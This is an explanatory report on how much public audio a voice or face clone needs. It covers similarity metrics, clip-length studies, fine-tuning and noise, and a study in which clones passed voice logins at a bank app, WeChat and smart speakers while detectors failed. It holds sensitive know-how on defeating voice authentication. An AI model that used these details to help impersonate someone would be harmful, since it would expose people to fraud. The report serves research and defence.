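# How much public audio and video it takes to clone a specific person

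## What counts as a copy of a person, and how copies are scored

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech, called a voice clone, that sounds like a particular real person. The program needs a reference recording of that person speaking and a text to read out. Talking-head generation uses one or more still pictures of a person and a soundtrack to make a video of that person speaking. Both techniques have ordinary uses, such as dubbing, but are also used for fraud and disinformation. Researchers, officials and advocates who speak in public leave usable recordings and pictures online, often in large amounts.

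How much of that material a convincing copy needs depends on who or what it has to convince. Voice authentication, which some banks use for logins, lets a caller in when a program finds the caller's speech close enough to a stored sample. A stranger who hears a clip on social media can compare it only with a general sense of how people talk, and perhaps with one earlier clip of the speaker. A colleague or relative has heard the speaker for years, including when tired, joking or angry. A forensic examiner already has a reason to doubt the recording, and has the instruments and time to test it.

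The same clip can pass with one of these judges and fail with another. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) cloned the voices of 100 public figures with a commercial system and tested the clones on programs and listeners. The four best speaker-recognition programs nearly always matched a clone to its source, with error rates of 3.0 to 4.6%. Listeners, most of whom could not name the voice, judged a clone and a real recording of the same person to be different people in 41% of responses. They said the same of two real recordings of one person in 31% of responses. The programs were public research models, whereas a bank's login may add anti-spoofing, which is designed to reject recorded or synthetic speech.

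People who know a voice tend to judge clones of it more critically than strangers do, but a clone can still persuade them. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found brain responses that suggest a finer-grained representation of voices a listener knows personally. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best equal, while 47 strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Participants rated their impressions of the voices and did not have to identify the clones. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closer to a real fraud with a mock scam involving seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one person in each pair received a call from a trusted number in the other's cloned voice. The combination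 was highly persuasive. Seven pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that a plausible number and a family emergency can make up for flaws that a friend might notice when calmer.

The examiner can look for evidence that relatives are unlikely to hear. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes two kinds: acoustic traces that the synthesis software leaves, and fine phonetic detail. For instance, a consonant slightly shifts the pitch of the vowel that follows it. In one experiment the survey reports, speech synthesisers reproduced this shift in common words but not in rare or unseen ones. But compression and noise can wipe out the acoustic traces, and phonetic analysis works poorly on short clips, so a ten-second voicemail forwarded through a messaging app may leave an examiner little to measure.

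### Why a short sample can be enough

Early speech synthesis joined up snippets of recorded speech, and as Sun and colleagues recount, each new voice required a new database. Present systems train on many speakers before copying a particular one; BASE TTS, a model from 2024, trained on more than 100,000 hours of speech. From such material a model learns what speakers have in common, such as how a vowel runs into a consonant, and how they differ, such as in pitch, breathiness and accent. The reference recording can then be short, because it only has to locate one person within the range of voices that the model can already produce.

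The same principle applies to faces. A model trained on videos of many people talking can animate a photograph of someone who wasn't in them, because it has learned how lips and cheeks move and takes the person's features from the photograph.

With this shortcut, if the sample doesn't reveal some trait, the model substitutes what is typical. Sun and colleagues note that such models drift towards the population average, so the speech sounds human but less like the individual, and that quality is uneven for accents that are scarce in the training data. A recording that is enough to copy a newsreader with a standard accent may therefore be too little for someone whose speech is unusual.

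The two main ways to use a person's recordings are zero-shot cloning and fine-tuning. Zero-shot cloning copies a voice the model never trained on, using a short reference recording and no further training. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) defines it strictly, as cloning from a single sample, with or without a transcript. Fine-tuning trains the model further on one person's recordings so that it copies that person better. It takes more speech and computing, and it produces a separate version of the model for each person. But according to the survey, fully fine-tuned models can be more expressive than zero-shot copies, which also tend to pick up noise from a poor reference recording.

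A private person with one voicemail greeting online is exposed mainly to zero-shot cloning. Someone with forty hours of lectures online is exposed to both methods, and a forger can also pick the cleanest half-minute of audio from those lectures.

### Speaker similarity

Researchers often score a clone without asking any listener. They run the clone and a real recording through a program that computes a speaker embedding for each, which is a list of numbers that represents who is speaking. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows from a common starting point:

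cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If an embedding had only two numbers, the real voice might be (3, 4) and the clone (4, 3), which can be drawn as two arrows from (0, 0). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each arrow has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Two arrows in the same direction score 1, whatever their lengths, and two at right angles score 0. Real embeddings are longer. The six programs in VIPBench trained specifically to tell speakers apart use between 192 and 512 numbers.

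A clone can score high on similarity with the right timbre but the wrong rhythm, because the embeddings used for scoring capture some features of a voice better than others. In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tried to predict measured features of a voice from its embedding. They predicted average pitch and timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch) well, but speaking rate, the length of sounds and the rise and fall of pitch poorly. The programs that produce embeddings are made to tell people apart, which requires only a few reliable differences rather than everything a copy must reproduce.

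The score also has no fixed scale, so a higher score from a different embedding program doesn't show that a copy is better. *CLEAR* (2025) measured the cloning system CosyVoice 2 with two embedding programs on the same test material and got 0.65 from one and 0.956 from the other. *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* (2025) used a third program and different material, and got 0.855 for the same system.

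A similarity score means little on its own, because real recordings can score about 0.6 whether they come from one person or from two people who sound alike. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), pairs of real recordings averaged 0.66 when they came from the same person and 0.09 when they came from different people. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used another program to find each speaker's closest match among some 220 people. Each match was a different person from the speaker, yet the pairs averaged 0.6.

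Embedding programs can also rank clones differently, so converting their scores to a common scale would not solve the problem. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how cloning systems represent queer and transgender voices, compared two groups of speakers whose voices the system ZONOS had cloned. One embedding program rated one group's clones as significantly closer to their originals, another reversed the order, and a third found no significant difference. Even scores from the same program may not be comparable. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the paper on the cloning system VALL-E left the reference recording out of the audio it scored, while the paper on its successor, VALL-E 2, left it in. A similarity score is of little use unless it is compared with scores for real recordings that the same program produced under the same conditions.

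### Listener ratings, EER and AUC

The usual alternative is to ask people. In the standard test, listeners rate a clip from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and researchers report the mean. The score can measure different things, because some studies ask how natural the speech sounds and others ask how much it resembles a given speaker. Listeners easily confuse the two. *VoiceStar* (2025) asked people to compare recordings for resemblance and explicitly told them to ignore naturalness and audio quality.

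Ratings from different papers can't be compared either. Yang and colleagues call such comparisons meaningless because each panel of listeners has its own rating habits, and they add that the best systems now score close together near the top of the scale. How listeners judge a clip also depends on the other clips they hear. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked listeners to label voices as human or AI-generated. Listeners labelled the same real recordings as human 81% of the time when the other clips were generic synthetic voices, and 62% of the time when the other clips were voice clones.

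The equal error rate (EER) is the common measure for systems that give a yes-or-no result. Setting a stricter threshold for acceptance means the system rejects more genuine callers but admits fewer impostors. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally frequent, so a lower EER means a better system. For example, a voice login that rejects 3 of 100 genuine callers and admits 3 of 100 impostors at that threshold has an EER of 3%.

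Researchers also use the EER to grade clones, but here a higher EER is better. They ask a program to separate clones of a person from that person's real speech. An EER of 0% means that the program separates them perfectly, so the clones are poor, and 50% means that it does no better than chance. Carbonneau and colleagues checked this method by giving programs only real speech from one speaker at a time. When they split the recordings at random, the EER was about 50%, as it should be. When they separated the short recordings from the long ones, it fell to between 30 and 39%. A mild change of tone, which doesn't affect who listeners think is speaking, lowered one program's EER to between 1 and 7%. Public recordings come from lecture halls, phones and studios, so part of any measured gap between a clone and its original may come from recording conditions rather than the voice.

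In this report, a detector is a program that judges whether a recording, picture or video is real or machine-made. Researchers often report its performance as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that it scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. With an AUC of 0.9, the fake gets the more suspicious score in nine out of ten pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

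Neither measure reflects how rare fakes are. Suppose a detector with an EER of 5% checks 1,000 clips of an official, 10 of which are fake. It will catch nine or ten of the fakes and flag about 50 genuine clips. If a press office disowned every flagged clip, most of the statements it disowned would be real.

### Sounding human, sounding like someone, behaving like someone

"Realistic" can mean that a cloned voice sounds human or that it sounds like its target, and much confusion about cloning comes from treating these as one property. In the first experiment by Lavan and colleagues, listeners took generic synthetic voices, which copy no one, for human 41% of the time. Tang and Groh observe that a clone can also pass as a human recording without sounding like its target. Other clones are recognisable but sound mechanical. Careful studies therefore measure the two properties separately. Bakkouche,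 McGhee and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of naturalness and of similarity for clones from three systems. One system came close to human speech, and the other two rated lower.

The two questions can give different results for the same kind of clone. When Barrington and colleagues asked whether a clone and a real recording came from the same person, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. Other listeners, asked whether a single voice was real or AI-generated, correctly identified clones about 60% of the time. Only the second group knew that some voices were artificial. Someone who picks up the phone is more like the first group, because they would naturally wonder whether the caller is really the director rather than whether the voice is a machine.

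Most scores don't measure whether a copy behaves like the target, which includes word choice, gesture and what the person knows. A text-to-speech program reads whatever text it is given, so even a perfect copy of a voice can say something the person never would. Rhythm and pronunciation habits are partly voice and partly behaviour, because people learn them. Speaker embeddings capture these traits worst, so a voice login may accept a clone that sounds slightly off to a close colleague.

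For people in public life, this third kind of likeness is only partly protected. Their favourite phrases, gestures and opinions are on record for anyone writing a clone's script to study, but their private knowledge is not. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no immediate defence against a cloned relative except a codeword agreed within the family. A codeword works only if it is hard to guess and nobody has said it in a recording.

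## How a voice copy changes from one second of audio to ten minutes

Before 2018, copying a voice that a program had not trained on could take tens of minutes of that person's speech and a transcript. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reported this requirement for an earlier system, VoiceLoop, and presented a new system that used a few seconds. The figure most people hear now is three seconds, a length that researchers chose to test in experiments. Copies often keep improving with longer recordings, and how much they improve depends on the program and the recording.

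### Where "three seconds" comes from

The three-second figure became prominent with VALL-E, a Microsoft system from January 2023. VALL-E, described in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), continues a speech recording much as a language model continues a text. First, an audio codec, a program that compresses sound, turns the reference recording into codes. It divides each second into 75 steps and describes each step with eight codes, each of which refers to one of 1,024 entries in a table. Three seconds of speech therefore become 3 × 75 × 8 = 1,800 codes. The first code in each step carries the broad features of the sound, including who is speaking, and the other seven add detail.

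VALL-E then receives a transcript of the reference recording, the new sentence and the codes of the reference recording. It predicts one code at a time, adding each to the sequence before predicting the next. A second model fills in the other seven codes for each step, and the codec turns the codes back into sound. VALL-E trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, whereas earlier systems had trained on 600 hours at most. One person usually reads a whole passage of an audiobook, so the most likely continuation of three seconds of someone's speech is more speech in the same voice. When the researchers withheld the reference codes from the first model, speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

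Listeners rated the copies of 40 audiobook readers' voices at 4.38 out of 5 for resemblance to the speaker, against 4.50 for real recordings. A speaker-recognition program measured a wider gap, with a similarity of 0.580 for copies and 0.754 for pairs of real recordings. The 40 readers' voices were not in the model's training data, but their recordings came from the same audiobook project as that data.

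In a harder test, Wang and colleagues varied the length of the reference recording using VCTK, a collection in which 108 people with various English accents read short sentences. The copies' similarity scores were 0.382 with three seconds of reference speech, 0.423 with five and 0.484 with ten. Real recordings of the same people scored 0.546, 0.591 and 0.620, so copies made from ten seconds of speech still scored lower than real speech compared with a three-second clip. Part of the copies' improvement probably comes from the measurement, because the scores for real speech rose too. A longer clip lets the scoring program measure the voice more reliably. The gap between the copies and real speech shrank only from 0.164 to 0.136.

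Wang and colleagues tested nothing shorter than three seconds, so their results don't show how little speech would have been enough. They say two 2018 papers, one by Jia and colleagues, had already achieved good results with three seconds, but only for speakers whose recordings were of the same kind as the training data.

Copies from short clips have improved since. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that VALL-E's successor had reached human parity on the audiobooks and on VCTK, both recordings of people reading aloud. On the audiobooks, listeners scored its copies 4.61 for similarity to the reference recording, and a different real recording of the same person 4.13. One likely reason is that this kind of model also reproduces the emotion and room acoustics of the clip it continues, so a copy can resemble that clip more closely than the speaker's own next sentence does.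 The scoring program still rated real recordings as more similar, at 0.779 against 0.643. Chen and colleagues add that the likeness depends on the length and quality of the reference recording and on background noise.

The security company McAfee took the figure to a general audience in a May 2023 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*, which said that three seconds of audio were enough to clone a voice. The report it promoted, *Beware the Artificial Impostor*, also says more loosely that "just a few seconds of audio" from a social media post or a voice note will do.

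The often repeated "85% match" comes from the same study, which International Business Times' *3 Seconds Of Audio Is All Generative AI Needs* quotes. McAfee's researchers gave a free tool three to four seconds of speech, and the clone matched one researcher's voice "at an estimated 85%". After training the model further, they estimated the match at 95%. Help Net Security's *Your voice could be your biggest vulnerability* also describes the 85% as the result of "one instance", and adds that the 95% took a small number of audio files.

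The 85% figure is an estimate for one voice and one tool. The quoted passage doesn't state a scale, so the figure can't be read as a speaker similarity of 0.85, and it isn't the share of people the clone would fool. McAfee's demonstration showed that a free tool could produce a recognisable copy from very little speech in 2023, but not how often that would happen with other voices or how much better the copy would have been with half a minute of speech.

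Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026), a security company's guide for consumers, still gives three seconds as enough and says the company's own researchers have confirmed it. The guide presents this as a change since 2023, when cloning supposedly needed "a decent audio sample", but VALL-E and McAfee's report had both already given the three-second figure that year. Since then, good systems have come to make better copies from the same amount of audio.

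### From one second to thirty

Besides the VALL-E experiment, five studies varied the length of the reference recording while keeping the cloning system the same. Jia and colleagues at Google asked listeners how similar the copies were to speakers from the VCTK collection. In *MambaVoiceCloning*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked listeners a similar question about a newer system, using the same collection. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (August 2026), Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues adapted a model that generates video with sound and scored its copies with speaker-recognition programs.

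Two studies from November 2026 used more than ten seconds of audio. In *RSE-TTS*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) copied 30 people's voices from longer and longer excerpts of one recording per person, then compared the copies with a separate recording of the same person. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) tested their company's commercial Turkish speech system on four speakers.

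| Study | Score | Result by length of reference recording |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Listeners' rating of similarity, 1 to 5 | 1 s: 2.85; 2 s: 3.17; 3 s: 3.31; 5 s: 3.28; 10 s: 3.18 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Listeners' rating of similarity, 1 to 5 | 2 s: 3.87; 4 s: 3.94; 6 s: 4.02; 8 s: 4.03 |
| Mikheev and colleagues | Speaker similarity | Rises up to 4 s, then almost flat |
| Ma and colleagues | Speaker similarity | 3 s: 0.378; 6 s: 0.448; 12 s: 0.518; 24 s: 0.569 |
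| Saygili and colleagues | Speaker similarity | 5 s: 0.56; 20 to 30 s: 0.64 to 0.67 |

The levels in different rows aren't comparable, but each row shows how the copies changed with more audio. In the first three studies, the copies stopped improving after a few seconds of audio, while in the last two they were still improving at twenty seconds.

A voice copy can stop improving while it still falls well short of the speaker's real voice. In the study by Jia and colleagues, listeners gave two real recordings of the same person an average similarity score of 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender 2.25. A copy made from one second of speech scored 2.85, a quarter of the way from the lower score to the higher one. A copy made from three seconds got 44% of the way, and longer recordings did no better. Similarly, when a program had to match each copy to the right person,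 its equal error rate fell from 17% with one second of speech to 11% with three, and then hardly changed.

The newer system from Kumar and colleagues started with a higher rating and gained only 0.16 points as the audio increased from two to eight seconds. Each rating had a margin of error of about 0.1 points.

Ma and colleagues found a larger effect. Lengthening the recording from three seconds to six raised the similarity by 0.070, going from six to 12 raised it by another 0.070, and going from 12 to 24 raised it by 0.051. All 30 copies were more similar to their speakers at 24 seconds than at three. But each extra second added less as the recordings got longer, from about 0.023 between three and six seconds to about 0.004 between 12 and 24.

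Someone with only three seconds of audio online would probably be copied less well than the three-second score of 0.378 suggests. The system uses two descriptions of the speaker, and the researchers varied only one, to isolate the part they were studying. The other, a conventional speaker embedding, always came from the full 24-second clip, so even the "three-second" copies drew on 24 seconds of speech.

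Commercial services tend to advertise a minimum from the low end of these curves. Mistral's *Text to Speech*, an undated product page from the French AI company, states that its Voxtral model can clone any voice from "as little as 2–3 seconds" and capture emotion, speaking style and accent. This is a vendor's claim, and the shortest clip a service accepts isn't necessarily the length that gives the best copy. Saygili and colleagues describe a service that also accepts three seconds, but they measured better results with 20 to 30.

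### Why some curves flatten early

A longer recording can improve a voice copy only if the model can store the extra information. Jia and colleagues' system reduces every reference recording to a speaker embedding of 256 numbers. It cuts the recording into overlapping 0.8-second windows, computes an embedding for each and averages them. More speech makes the average steadier, but it still consists of 256 numbers, and the network that computes them was trained only to distinguish speakers.

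Averaging also has diminishing returns. If every stretch of speech gave an independent estimate of the voice, the random error in the average would shrink with the square root of the number of stretches. The error would fall to half its one-second level after four seconds and to a quarter after sixteen. After that the average is about as accurate as it will get, and more audio can't add what the embedding can't represent. Jia and colleagues attributed the plateau to the embedding's small capacity. Kumar and colleagues' system also averages the whole recording into one list of numbers, and its curve flattens in much the same way.

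The system of Ma and colleagues can store more information about a recording. It condenses the recording and its transcript into eight lists of 768 numbers, or 6,144 in all, which is 24 times as many as in the Google system. Its training also differs, because the model has to use these numbers to reproduce another recording of the same speaker. This favors details that help to reproduce speech, even if they don't help to identify anyone.

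Some of those details concern delivery. When the researchers gave the system a slow reading by the same speaker, its copies ran 13.4% longer than copies from a normal reading, and a fast reading made them 7.0% shorter. The conventional speaker embedding was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the eight lists. In a separate test with 63 people, Ma and colleagues tried to predict the embedding of another recording of the same person. The conventional embedding and the eight lists scored about the same alone (0.438 and 0.439) and higher together (0.469), so each contained information about the voice that the other lacked. Pace and pauses show up over whole sentences rather than single sounds, which may be one reason this system still benefited from a longer clip.

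Capacity can't be the only explanation. The video model of Mikheev and colleagues uses a compressed version of the reference recording itself while it generates new speech, yet its copies stopped improving once the recording reached four seconds. Below two seconds the copies deteriorated sharply, and the researchers suspect the program that computes the speaker embedding is the cause. They don't explain the plateau, but they trained the model with reference recordings of no more than four seconds. The plateau may therefore be due more to this training than to how much information about a voice four seconds of audio contains.

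The system built by Saygili and colleagues worked best with 20 to 30 seconds of reference audio and broke down with longer clips. When a speech recogniser transcribed the cloned speech, it got nearly half the characters wrong with a 60-second reference and 90% wrong with a 120-second one. This software limit doesn't protect the speaker, because anyone who has two minutes of speech can trim it to thirty seconds.

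A model's training on other people's voices can matter more than the length of the recording. Jia and colleagues trained the part of their system that recognises speakers on collections of different sizes and left the rest unchanged. Listeners rated the copies' similarity at 2.43 when the collection had about 2,400 speakers and 3.03 when it had 18,000. That gain of 0.60 is larger than the 0.46 gained by lengthening the reference recording from one second to three, although the larger collection also differed in kind, so its size may not account for the whole gain. More training data also eventually stops helping. Chen and colleagues found that VALL-E 2 did nearly as well after 10,000 hours of training speech as after 50,000.

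A recording that someone posted years ago can become more useful to a forger as voice-cloning models improve. Newer models reproduce the general patterns of human speech better and retain more of the detail in the same clip.

### What minutes and hours add

Fine-tuning avoids the problem of limited capacity because it changes the model itself, or a small add-on to it, to fit the speaker. In 2018, Jia and colleagues already expected that using more than a few seconds of speech would require something like this.

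In *Alania-2*, fine-tuning a copy takes one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of training on one data-centre processor. For four speakers, average similarity rose from 0.651 with an ordinary zero-shot clone to 0.770 after fine-tuning. That gain of about 0.12 is at least as large as the same system's gain from lengthening the reference recording from five seconds to thirty. The fine-tuned copies were slightly less accurate in their wording, with a character error rate of 2.6% instead of 1.9%. Four speakers are a small sample, and Saygili and colleagues did not use a listening panel to confirm that people hear the difference.

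More training audio did not reliably improve the copy. For one speaker, a copy fine-tuned on 580 seconds of speech, almost ten minutes, scored 0.68, while a copy fine-tuned on 78 seconds scored 0.72. Saygili and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05, so the extra speech brought no visible benefit, but this result does not show that it did harm. They suggest that the amount of training speech matters less than whether it comes from the same recording session as the speech used for the comparison.

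Training on hours of speech can make a copy sound worse. Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises*, fine-tuned a small speech model separately on six audiobook readers, using 3.5 to 18.5 hours of speech from each. Similarity rose for every speaker they evaluated, but sound quality, which a program estimated on a scale from 1 to 5, rose only for the three readers with less than four hours, by 0.03 to 0.42 points. It stayed the same for a reader with almost 14 hours and fell by 0.27 and 0.41 points for the two with about 18.

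Purwar and Choudhary blame the uniformity of the long recordings rather than the amount of audio. The long recordings came from a different collection and varied less in loudness and quality. They argue that fine-tuning on uniform material teaches a model the flaws of the recording along with the voice. If every recording has the same hiss, nothing in the training data distinguishes the hiss from the voice. With six speakers and two collections, the study can't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity, but it does show that additional hours don't always make a better copy.

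Going from seconds to a minute or two of suitable speech measurably improves a forger's voice copy if they fine-tune a model. There is only weak evidence that ten minutes or ten hours improves it further.

### Noise, accent and language

The studies that show the effect of clip length most clearly used recordings of people reading aloud into good microphones. Public recordings are often worse, and noise can harm a copy more than a short clip does. When Saygili and colleagues used reference recordings with background noise only 12 decibels below the speech (about a quarter of its amplitude), their system left out 29 to 49% of the words. Copies made from the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording scored slightly higher than copies made from the first 20 seconds (0.672 against 0.637), but this gap is again smaller than the 0.05 they consider meaningful.

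Some systems copy the recording conditions along with the voice. When VALL-E copies a speaker in an echoing room, the copy echoes too. Mikheev and colleagues report that their model picks up the acoustic quirks of the reference recording, whereas several competing systems turn any reference into clean, studio-like speech that resembles the speaker less. An echo from a lecture hall would sound odd in a faked phone call but natural in a faked conference clip. Noise can be partly removed, and Mikheev and colleagues found that cleaning up amateur recordings improved the copies, so a bad microphone isn't reliable protection against cloning.

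VALL-E copies voices less well when the accent is unfamiliar. It was trained on audiobooks with little variety of accent, and listeners rated its copies 0.12 points below real speech on similar audiobooks but 0.48 points below on the accented speakers of VCTK. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to that lack of variety. In the Google system, the part that recognises speakers was trained only on North American English, and the system's copies of British speakers sometimes had a different accent. Some listeners gave such copies lower ratings, while others remarked that tone and inflection were still very similar.

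This limit seems to be easing, at least for English accents. VALL-E 2 was also trained on English audiobooks, but Chen and colleagues reported that it reached human parity on VCTK. The results provide little evidence about speakers of languages or dialects with less recorded speech.

The likeness usually weakens too when the copy speaks a different language from the reference recording. In tests by Mikheev and colleagues, this lowered similarity by about 0.05 on average. The Turkish system did much worse, with a similarity of only 0.41 when it made English speakers talk in Turkish. A model more than four times as large, which the same company had trained on its Turkish data, reached 0.64, although the company tested the smaller model before the final stage of its training. Pronunciation can also suffer. A system that Kumar and colleagues trained on English alone sometimes misplaced the stress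 in long German compounds. Mistral claims that Voxtral can reproduce a voice in another language, and it lists nine languages.

An official who has only spoken English in public may therefore be somewhat harder to copy convincingly in Turkish than in English. How much harder depends on the model, and listeners who have never heard the official speak Turkish have no real example to compare the copy with.

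### People with hours of talks online

For someone who speaks in public regularly, the amount of audio stopped being the constraint long ago. A single 45-minute lecture contains 90 thirty-second clips, and thirty seconds was the longest clip length that worked well in the Turkish system. The lecture is also nine times as long as the five minutes that the system's fine-tuning uses at most. Taking recordings down may have other benefits, but it will still leave a forger enough speech. A researcher who deleted 99% of forty hours of online talks would leave 24 minutes.

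The steep part of the curves still applies to private people, however. Someone whose only public recording is a three-second greeting gives a forger less to work with than someone who has posted a half-minute video. Advice to post less audio therefore makes some sense for an organisation's junior staff or a public figure's relatives, but very little for the organisation's director.

The later hours of an archive give a forger more recordings to choose from. VALL-E's copies keep the emotion of the reference recording, and the copies made by Ma and colleagues keep its pace. An archive with both relaxed interviews and heated debates includes examples of several moods. Recordings of a person who only reads prepared statements show less of this range, even if they add up to many hours.

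## One 15-second recording against voice logins: the Zhejiang University study

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From One Stolen Utterance*, tested voice clones on voice logins. A speaker similarity score doesn't show whether a clone would get into someone's account, because each login sets its own threshold for a match. The team works at Zhejiang University in China and is not the one that built VALL-E. They assumed an attacker with no technical training who has one recording of each person, under 15 seconds long, and uses cloning systems without fine-tuning them. In earlier studies, attackers either copied people whose voices the cloning model had already trained on or needed between five minutes and an hour of speech.

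The researchers took recordings of 7,182 people from six public collections and recruited 18 students. They made 469,844 clones with five cloning systems. Three turn text into speech, and the other two change a recording of one person to sound like another.

The researchers tested eight voice authentication systems. Three were open-source speaker-recognition programs that had no anti-spoofing and compared new recordings with about 30 seconds of each user's speech. The other five were a commercial service from the Chinese speech company iFLYTEK, the messaging app WeChat, the app of an unnamed national bank, and two smart speakers, Amazon's Echo and Alibaba's Tmall Genie. The table gives the best result any cloning system achieved on each measure.

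| Login | People copied | Clones accepted | People for whom at least one clone passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three open-source programs | 7,182 | 86 to 97% | 97 to 99% within ten tries |
| iFLYTEK | 469 | 81% | 99% within ten tries |
| WeChat | 18 | 30% | 81% within ten tries |
| National bank's app | 18 | 45% | 69% within three tries |
| Amazon Echo | 18 | 83 to 100%, depending on the task | not reported |
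| Tmall Genie | 18 | 100% | not reported |

The highest figure for the open-source programs, which anyone can download, was 96.6%, while WeChat and the bank's app rejected most clones. Wang and colleagues could not inspect how either app checks voices, so they can't say why the results differed. The tests also differed, since those on the apps used strings of Mandarin digits and a few students' voices, while those on the open-source programs used English sentences and thousands of voices.

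Smart speakers were the easiest commercial products to fool. The Tmall Genie and the Echo both mistook the best clones for their owner's voice and read out private information. The clones also completed purchases in every trial on the Tmall Genie and in 83% of trials on the Echo.

### The bank trial

The bank's app asks the customer to read a new random string of eight digits at each login. This stops a thief from replaying an old recording, but a text-to-speech program can read out any digits. With each cloning system, the researchers made six clones of each of the 18 volunteers, three from a recording of ordinary prose and three from a recording of digits. Of the 108 clones made with the better system, 49 (45.4%) passed.

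The app locks after a few failures, so Wang and colleagues also measured the share of people a thief could impersonate within three tries, which they report as 69.45%. No whole number of people out of 18 gives that percentage, but 25 out of 36 is within rounding of it, so the figure appears to average the results for the two kinds of recording.

If each try had an independent 45.4% chance of success, all three would fail with a probability of 0.546³ ≈ 0.163, so at least one would succeed for about 84% of people. The observed 69% is lower, which suggests that some voices passed repeatedly while others kept failing.

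Some people's voices do seem to resist a particular combination of cloning system and login, though nobody can tell from the outside whether their own does. The bank trial alone is weak evidence for this. The other cloning system passed 31.5% of the time there. If every try had the same chance of passing, it would have succeeded for 68% of people within three tries, and the researchers observed 67%. WeChat's results are stronger evidence. With a 30% pass rate, the same system should have succeeded for 97% of people within ten tries, but it succeeded for only 57%.

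The researchers used cloned voices to complete a transfer and a cash-machine withdrawal. But the volunteers had agreed to take part, and the bank also requires other proof of identity, which the researchers did not try to defeat. The 69% therefore measures how often the voice check failed, and is of little use for estimating how many customers a thief could rob. The bank acknowledged the weakness and asked the team to delay publication by six months.

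### Recording length, noise and the speaker

Wang and colleagues varied the length and the noise of the reference recording separately, using audiobook readers' voices.

| What they varied | Clones accepted |
|---|---|
| Length of the recording | 5 s: 65%; 10 s: 76%; 15 s: 80%; 20 s: 84%; 25 s: 83%; 30 s: 85% |
| How far the speech was above the noise | 0 dB: 4%; 10 dB: 22%; 20 dB: 58%; 30 dB: 80%; 40 dB: 85%; 50 dB: 85% |

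The first row levels off, much like the similarity curves in the previous section. Lengthening the recording from five to 15 seconds let 15 more clones in every hundred through, and doubling it to 30 seconds added fewer than five.

Noise mattered far more. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, where the speech has ten times the amplitude of the noise, the acceptance rate was lower than with five seconds of clean audio. Clones usually succeed at about 30 decibels, which the researchers equate with a quiet office. They added the noise artificially to good recordings, and noise removal may undo part of its effect. The clips they used to test the apps and smart speakers were clean, so a phone call or a compressed social media video might have produced weaker clones.

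The speaker's sex made no measurable difference. A 2021 study by Wenger and colleagues, with fewer than 100 participants, found that attacks succeeded over 20% more often against women. With 7,047 speakers, Wang and colleagues estimated a gap of 0.26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.97. Age had a small effect. Clones of people in their seventies passed 5.6 points less often than clones of teenagers, and most age groups in between differed from the teenagers by two or three points.

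Differences between accents varied by login system. One open-source program accepted 59% of the voice clones that one cloning system made of 31 Nigerian English speakers, and 92% of those it made of 120 speakers of British and Irish dialects. A second program accepted 96% and 98%, respectively. iFLYTEK's service accepted 95% for the Nigerian speakers but only 70% for the British and Irish ones. The two sets of recordings may differ in quality as well as accent, but an accent that is rare in training data is clearly not a dependable defence.

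### Thirty listeners and three detectors

The team also played 100 pairs of recordings, each with one real and one cloned voice, to each of 30 people aged 18 to 30 from their campus. All the listeners knew that some voices were synthetic. They judged clones from the best system, the commercial service ElevenLabs, to be genuine 68% of the time and real voices to be genuine 69% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart. They judged 67% of the ElevenLabs clones to be the same person as the real recording.

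Wang and colleagues emphasise the effect of listeners' attitudes to voice cloning on how often clones fooled them. The 20 listeners who disliked voice cloning were fooled 53% of the time, and the other ten 64% of the time. The researchers report no significance test for this gap, and it may be due to chance. When they compared 15 men with 15 women, each group's average had a margin of error of about ten points. Tang and Groh's larger test, which used public figures' voices, is a better guide to what listeners accept.

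Two of the three detectors look for signs of synthetic speech. On collections from ASVspoof, a series of anti-spoofing competitions, their equal error rates were 1.1% and 2.9%. On the Zhejiang clones, those rates rose to 46%, which is close to guessing, and 16%. The better detector's rate ranged from 4% to 26% depending on which system had made the clone. At its average rate of 16%, a bank would turn away about one genuine caller in six. A bank may have a better detector, trained on its own phone calls.

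The third detector, Meta's AudioSeal, looks for an inaudible watermark that a cloning tool has added to its output. It made almost no errors on clones with its own watermark and was useless on clones with a different watermark or none. It can work only if the makers of cloning tools add a watermark it can detect.

### Voice login in late 2026

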